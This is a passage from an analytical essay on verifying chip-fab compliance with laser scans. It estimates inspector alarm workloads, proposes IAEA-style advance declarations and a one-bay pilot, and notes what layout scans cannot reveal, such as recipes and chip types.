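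| Detection falls to 50% | 10 | 1 in 21 |
| Matching clears 99% | 2 | 1 in 3 |
| Matching clears 80% | 40 | 1 in 45 |
| No matching at all | 199 | 1 in 222 |
| 1,000 changes, still 1 relevant | 50 | 1 in 57 |
| 20 false alarms as well | 30 | 1 in 34 |

The workload depends mostly on the number of changes and the share of harmless ones that matching clears. Raising that share from 95 to 99 per cent removes four fifths of the remaining harmless alarms. The detection rate barely affects the workload, because it applies to only one change, but it determines how often inspectors miss a relevant change. At 90 per cent, they would miss one in ten, however short the list of alarms was.

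Whether the list is too long also depends on how long each alarm takes to resolve. Suppose two inspectors each spend six hours a day for two days resolving alarms, or 24 hours in total. They can resolve 48 alarms if each takes half an hour, but only 12 if each takes two hours because they have to find an engineer and look up a work order.

The 11 alarms in the main example fit within either limit. If matching clears only 80 per cent, the 41 alarms fit only if each takes little time to check. With no matching, 200 alarms would take 100 hours even at half an hour each. Routine retooling therefore looks manageable in the main example, but moderately worse records could make it unmanageable.

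The example also assumes, generously, that there is something to find on every visit. If an operator made a relevant undeclared change before only one visit in 100, inspectors would resolve about 1,000 harmless alarms over those 100 visits and have a 90 per cent chance of getting an alarm for the relevant change. An inspector who has checked several hundred harmless alarms in a row may give the next one only a quick look, which would lower the detection rate in a way that measuring the scanner's performance would not reveal.

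### Declaring work in advance

Nuclear safeguards provide a precedent for matching changes with declared work. The IAEA guide to enrichment plants lists features that make a plant easier to safeguard, including a practical change control process and a detailed operating programme that the operator supplies in advance. The change control process tracks physical changes to the plant and changes to its operating procedures or policies. States also have to tell the IAEA about planned modifications to their plants.

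The guide describes a stricter arrangement for nuclear material, called mailbox declarations. The operator records, typically every day, what the plant has received, shipped or processed, in a place the IAEA controls. The operator can't withdraw an entry, and keeps each uranium cylinder in an agreed place for an agreed time in case inspectors select it. Inspectors can then arrive at random times and check recent entries against the cylinders.

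A fab could use a similar system for its tools, although this is a suggestion and not an existing practice:

1. Before starting a job, the operator files the tool's type, serial number, outline, location and planned dates.
2. The inspectors' system adds the time of filing. The operator can later add a correction but can't delete the original entry.
3. If the operator removes a tool, it stays on site for an agreed number of days so that inspectors can check it and ask where it is going.
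4. After the next scan, the software clears a change only if its location, outline and timing agree with an entry.
5. Inspectors visit whatever remains.

For example, the operator might declare a 2 by 3 m etcher in bay 14, with two pumps below it. If the scan shows an object of that size within a few centimetres of the declared position, the software clears it. A third pump would remain on the list because the operator had not declared it.

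The operator would have to file entries before inspectors arrive. Otherwise, it could declare any tool that the inspectors were about to find.

Much of the information needed for a declaration should already exist. *Tool Install*, a page by the fab builder Exyte, describes contractors using digital twins, or detailed virtual models, to simulate an installation before physical work begins. McKinsey's *Ramping up at warp speed* recommends that fab managers prepare a plan showing the order in which they will install tools and when responsibility for each tool passes from one group to another. These models and plans would be good starting points.

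But the actual work may differ from the plan. McKinsey recommends such a plan partly because fab managers often fail to agree on responsibilities and timelines, and contractors at the fab that Ghosh studied struggled to keep up with changing conditions. A wrong bay number or a delayed delivery would cause a harmless change to trigger an alarm. The 95 per cent in the example is therefore a guess, and it is the input that most needs measuring.

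Matching can also wrongly clear an alarm. An operator could declare an ordinary tool and install a restricted one with a similar outline. The overall detection rate has to account for this risk. If the scan reveals 95 per cent of relevant changes and matching wrongly clears 5 per cent of those, inspectors find 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, of the relevant changes.

Random checks of the cleared changes would help, but an inspector's chance of picking a wrongly cleared change is only as high as the share of changes checked. In the example, matching clears about 189 harmless changes. If it also wrongly clears the relevant one, an inspector who checks 19 of these 190 changes has a 10 per cent chance of picking it. It would be better to check the serial number of every new lithography tool, even when the tool matches its entry perfectly, and use random checks for the rest.

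Operators might object that advance declarations would reveal their investment plans. They could instead file a cryptographic digest of each entry and reveal the contents during the next visit. But an operator could file digests of many made-up jobs and reveal only the one that explained a suspicious change. To prevent this, operators would have to reveal every entry once its planned date had passed, including those for cancelled jobs.

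### What other remedies might hide

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce the number of alarms. A 10 cm threshold would remove those caused by sagging cables and panels left slightly open. It would also miss a gas tube fixed along a wall, although a 1 cm threshold would miss many of those too. It would miss small movements of whole tools, but an operator gains little by moving an etcher 8 cm. Retooling would still cause most of its alarms, because a new tool usually differs from the old one by far more than 10 cm.

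Inspectors could also tell the software to ignore, or mask, some areas, such as aisles, desks and the space around the overhead rails. If the masks covered 15 per cent of the room and relevant changes were equally likely anywhere, inspectors would miss an extra 15 per cent of those changes. But an operator who knew where the masks were could put every undeclared object inside them. Masks should therefore be as small as possible. A mask for the transport vehicles could cover only the narrow band below the ceiling where they run, and inspectors could check the aisles by eye.

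A better option is to track whole tools. The software would compare the outline of each tool with the equipment list and report only tools that were new, missing or in a different place, rather than every altered surface. An open panel or a different hose would no longer cause an alarm, but neither would a new gas connection or an upgrade inside the same cabinet.

Current software might not do this well from the scan alone. The AI agents that Du and colleagues tested corrected their models by measuring the distance between model and scan, which helped little where components sat flush against each other. In a fab, an old tool with a narrow new one against its side might look like a single larger cabinet. Starting from the declared outlines should help, because they would show where the old cabinet ought to end.

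Updating the baseline after each approved change, as inspectors do at Onkalo, prevents that change from raising an alarm again at later visits. If 200 changes took place between each pair of visits and nobody updated the baseline, the fifth comparison could contain up to 1,000 differences. Inspectors wouldn't have to scan the whole room again to update it, because they could replace only the approved areas with data from the new scan. They should keep the older versions in case they approve a change by mistake.

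Inspectors also need to keep the explanations for past changes. Durst and colleagues describe virtual models, developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which inspectors can attach questions and notes from earlier checks to the equipment. Durst and colleagues priced the computer and software at $200,000, and the model of a small or medium-sized nuclear plant at another $50,000. Such a model could save an inspector from asking about the same relocated pump every year, although somebody would have to keep it up to date as well.

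Limiting the baseline to lithography tools would reduce the alarms most. If 30 of the 1,000 tools were lithography machines and workers replaced them as often as the others, they would account for about 6 of the 199 harmless changes. After matching, inspectors would face an average of 0.3 harmless alarms per visit, but they would miss any change that involved only other tools.

Such a narrow focus also has some precedent. The IAEA guide classifies production-limiting equipment as essential so that inspectors can routinely verify that nobody has modified it. Lithography machines could have the same role if they limited the fab's output, although tagging and counting them would still be simpler than scanning them.

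For a baseline that covers more than lithography, the best combination is probably to track whole tools, require advance declarations and update the model after every visit. Like masking, these measures can hide changes, but inspectors can reduce that risk by reading serial numbers and keeping old scans. There is no similar safeguard for a large masked area.

### Changes that leave every tool in place

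An operator can change what a fab makes without moving any tools, so a short list of alarms would not show that the fab was complying.

Lithography tools project the circuit design onto the wafer from patterned plates called masks (unrelated to the masked areas in a scan). The same machines can make a different chip with a different set of masks. Each tool also follows a recipe, a stored list of settings such as temperature, gas flow and time. Engineers can change a recipe, or the software that runs it, from a screen.

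TSMC's business shows how flexible a production line can be. Wei said customers use TSMC's 3-nanometre technology for smartphones, AI, cars and connected devices. In the first quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 20 per cent from the previous quarter, while its smartphone revenue fell 11 per cent. Part of this change may reflect new capacity or different prices, but it suggests that the product mix can shift considerably within three months.

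Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month and switches 2,000 of them from phone processors to large AI processors made with the same process. At about 60 chips per wafer, it could make 120,000 AI chips a month, before allowing for defects, and laser scans from before and after the switch would match.

Wei also said that TSMC uses capacity flexibly among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes and is trying to get more wafers out of its existing fabs. Inspectors could therefore count the tools correctly and still underestimate how many advanced chips a fab could make. *TSMC 2025 Fourth Quarter Earnings Conference* (Nenni, 2026), a post on an industry forum, quotes a figure of 305 distinct process technologies at TSMC. The post is weak evidence for the exact number, but a scan of a bay could hardly show which of several processes its tools were running.

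Laser scans can therefore answer some questions about a fab but not others:

| Question | Can a layout scan answer it? |
|---|---|
| Has the operator added a tool? | Yes, if it is in view and the baseline covers that spot |
| Has the operator removed a tool? | Yes, if its old position is in view |
| Has the operator moved a tool? | Yes, if the move exceeds the threshold |
| Is this the machine in the declaration? | No, inspectors have to check its serial number |
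| Has an engineer upgraded the inside? | Usually not |
| Which recipe is the tool running? | No |
| Which chip is the fab making? | No |
| How many wafers has it processed? | No |

To answer the last three, inspectors would need recipe records, a register of masks and counts of wafers. The IAEA guide suggests using some of the operator's process data in a similar way. If the data agree with another source that inspectors have authenticated, they add some confidence that the plant is running as declared. The guide also warns against collecting more data than people can easily review. A fab's production records could easily cause that problem, and chipmakers would probably guard their recipes even more closely than their floor plans.

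Layout checks could still be worthwhile. If inspectors know which tools are present, an operator has to work within the limits of those tools or risk being caught adding more. But under an agreement that restricts particular chips, inspectors would also need to check the production process and the finished chips.

### A pilot in one bay

A pilot in part of a fab could replace most of the assumptions in the worked example with measurements. A 1,000 square metre area would hold roughly 100 tools, and inspectors could probably scan it in about seven hours. The pilot could start in an old fab that is due to close, such as one of the two that TSMC plans to wind down, because its layout should be less sensitive. Most of the changes there would be removals, though, so a second trial in a busy fab would be necessary.

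The pilot could work as follows:

1. Inspectors make a baseline and check it against the equipment list. They then scan the bay again while the operator keeps everything in place. Any alarm from this comparison is a false alarm.
2. They return every month for a year. The operator declares all tool work in advance.
3. Between visits, a referee arranges secret test changes, such as adding an empty cabinet, moving a small tool or replacing one tool with another of the same size. Some visits have no test changes.
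4. Inspectors record the cause of every alarm, whether matching cleared it, and how many hours they and the operator's staff spent on it.
5. A second team searches the same bay without a scanner, using the equipment list and tags.

Using more test changes would give a more precise estimate of the detection rate. If inspectors found 90 out of 100, the true rate would probably be between 83 and 94 per cent, but if they found 27 out of 30, the range would be 74 to 97 per cent. A hundred test changes would mean eight or nine a month on average. This is far more than inspectors would expect from a real violator, so they would probably search more carefully than usual, making the measured rate somewhat too high.

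Scaling the results to a full cleanroom would also require separate figures for tool changes and for false alarms and stray carts. A cleanroom ten times larger than the bay should produce about ten times as many false alarms and stray carts per visit, however often inspectors come. Tool changes build up between visits, so a yearly inspection of the full cleanroom could find about 120 times as many as a monthly inspection of the bay.

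Both sides should agree on a pass mark before the first scan, such as two inspectors resolving all the alarms from a full cleanroom within two days. They should also compare the teams with and without a scanner. If the team without one finds as many of the test changes in less time, tags and an equipment list would be the better choice.
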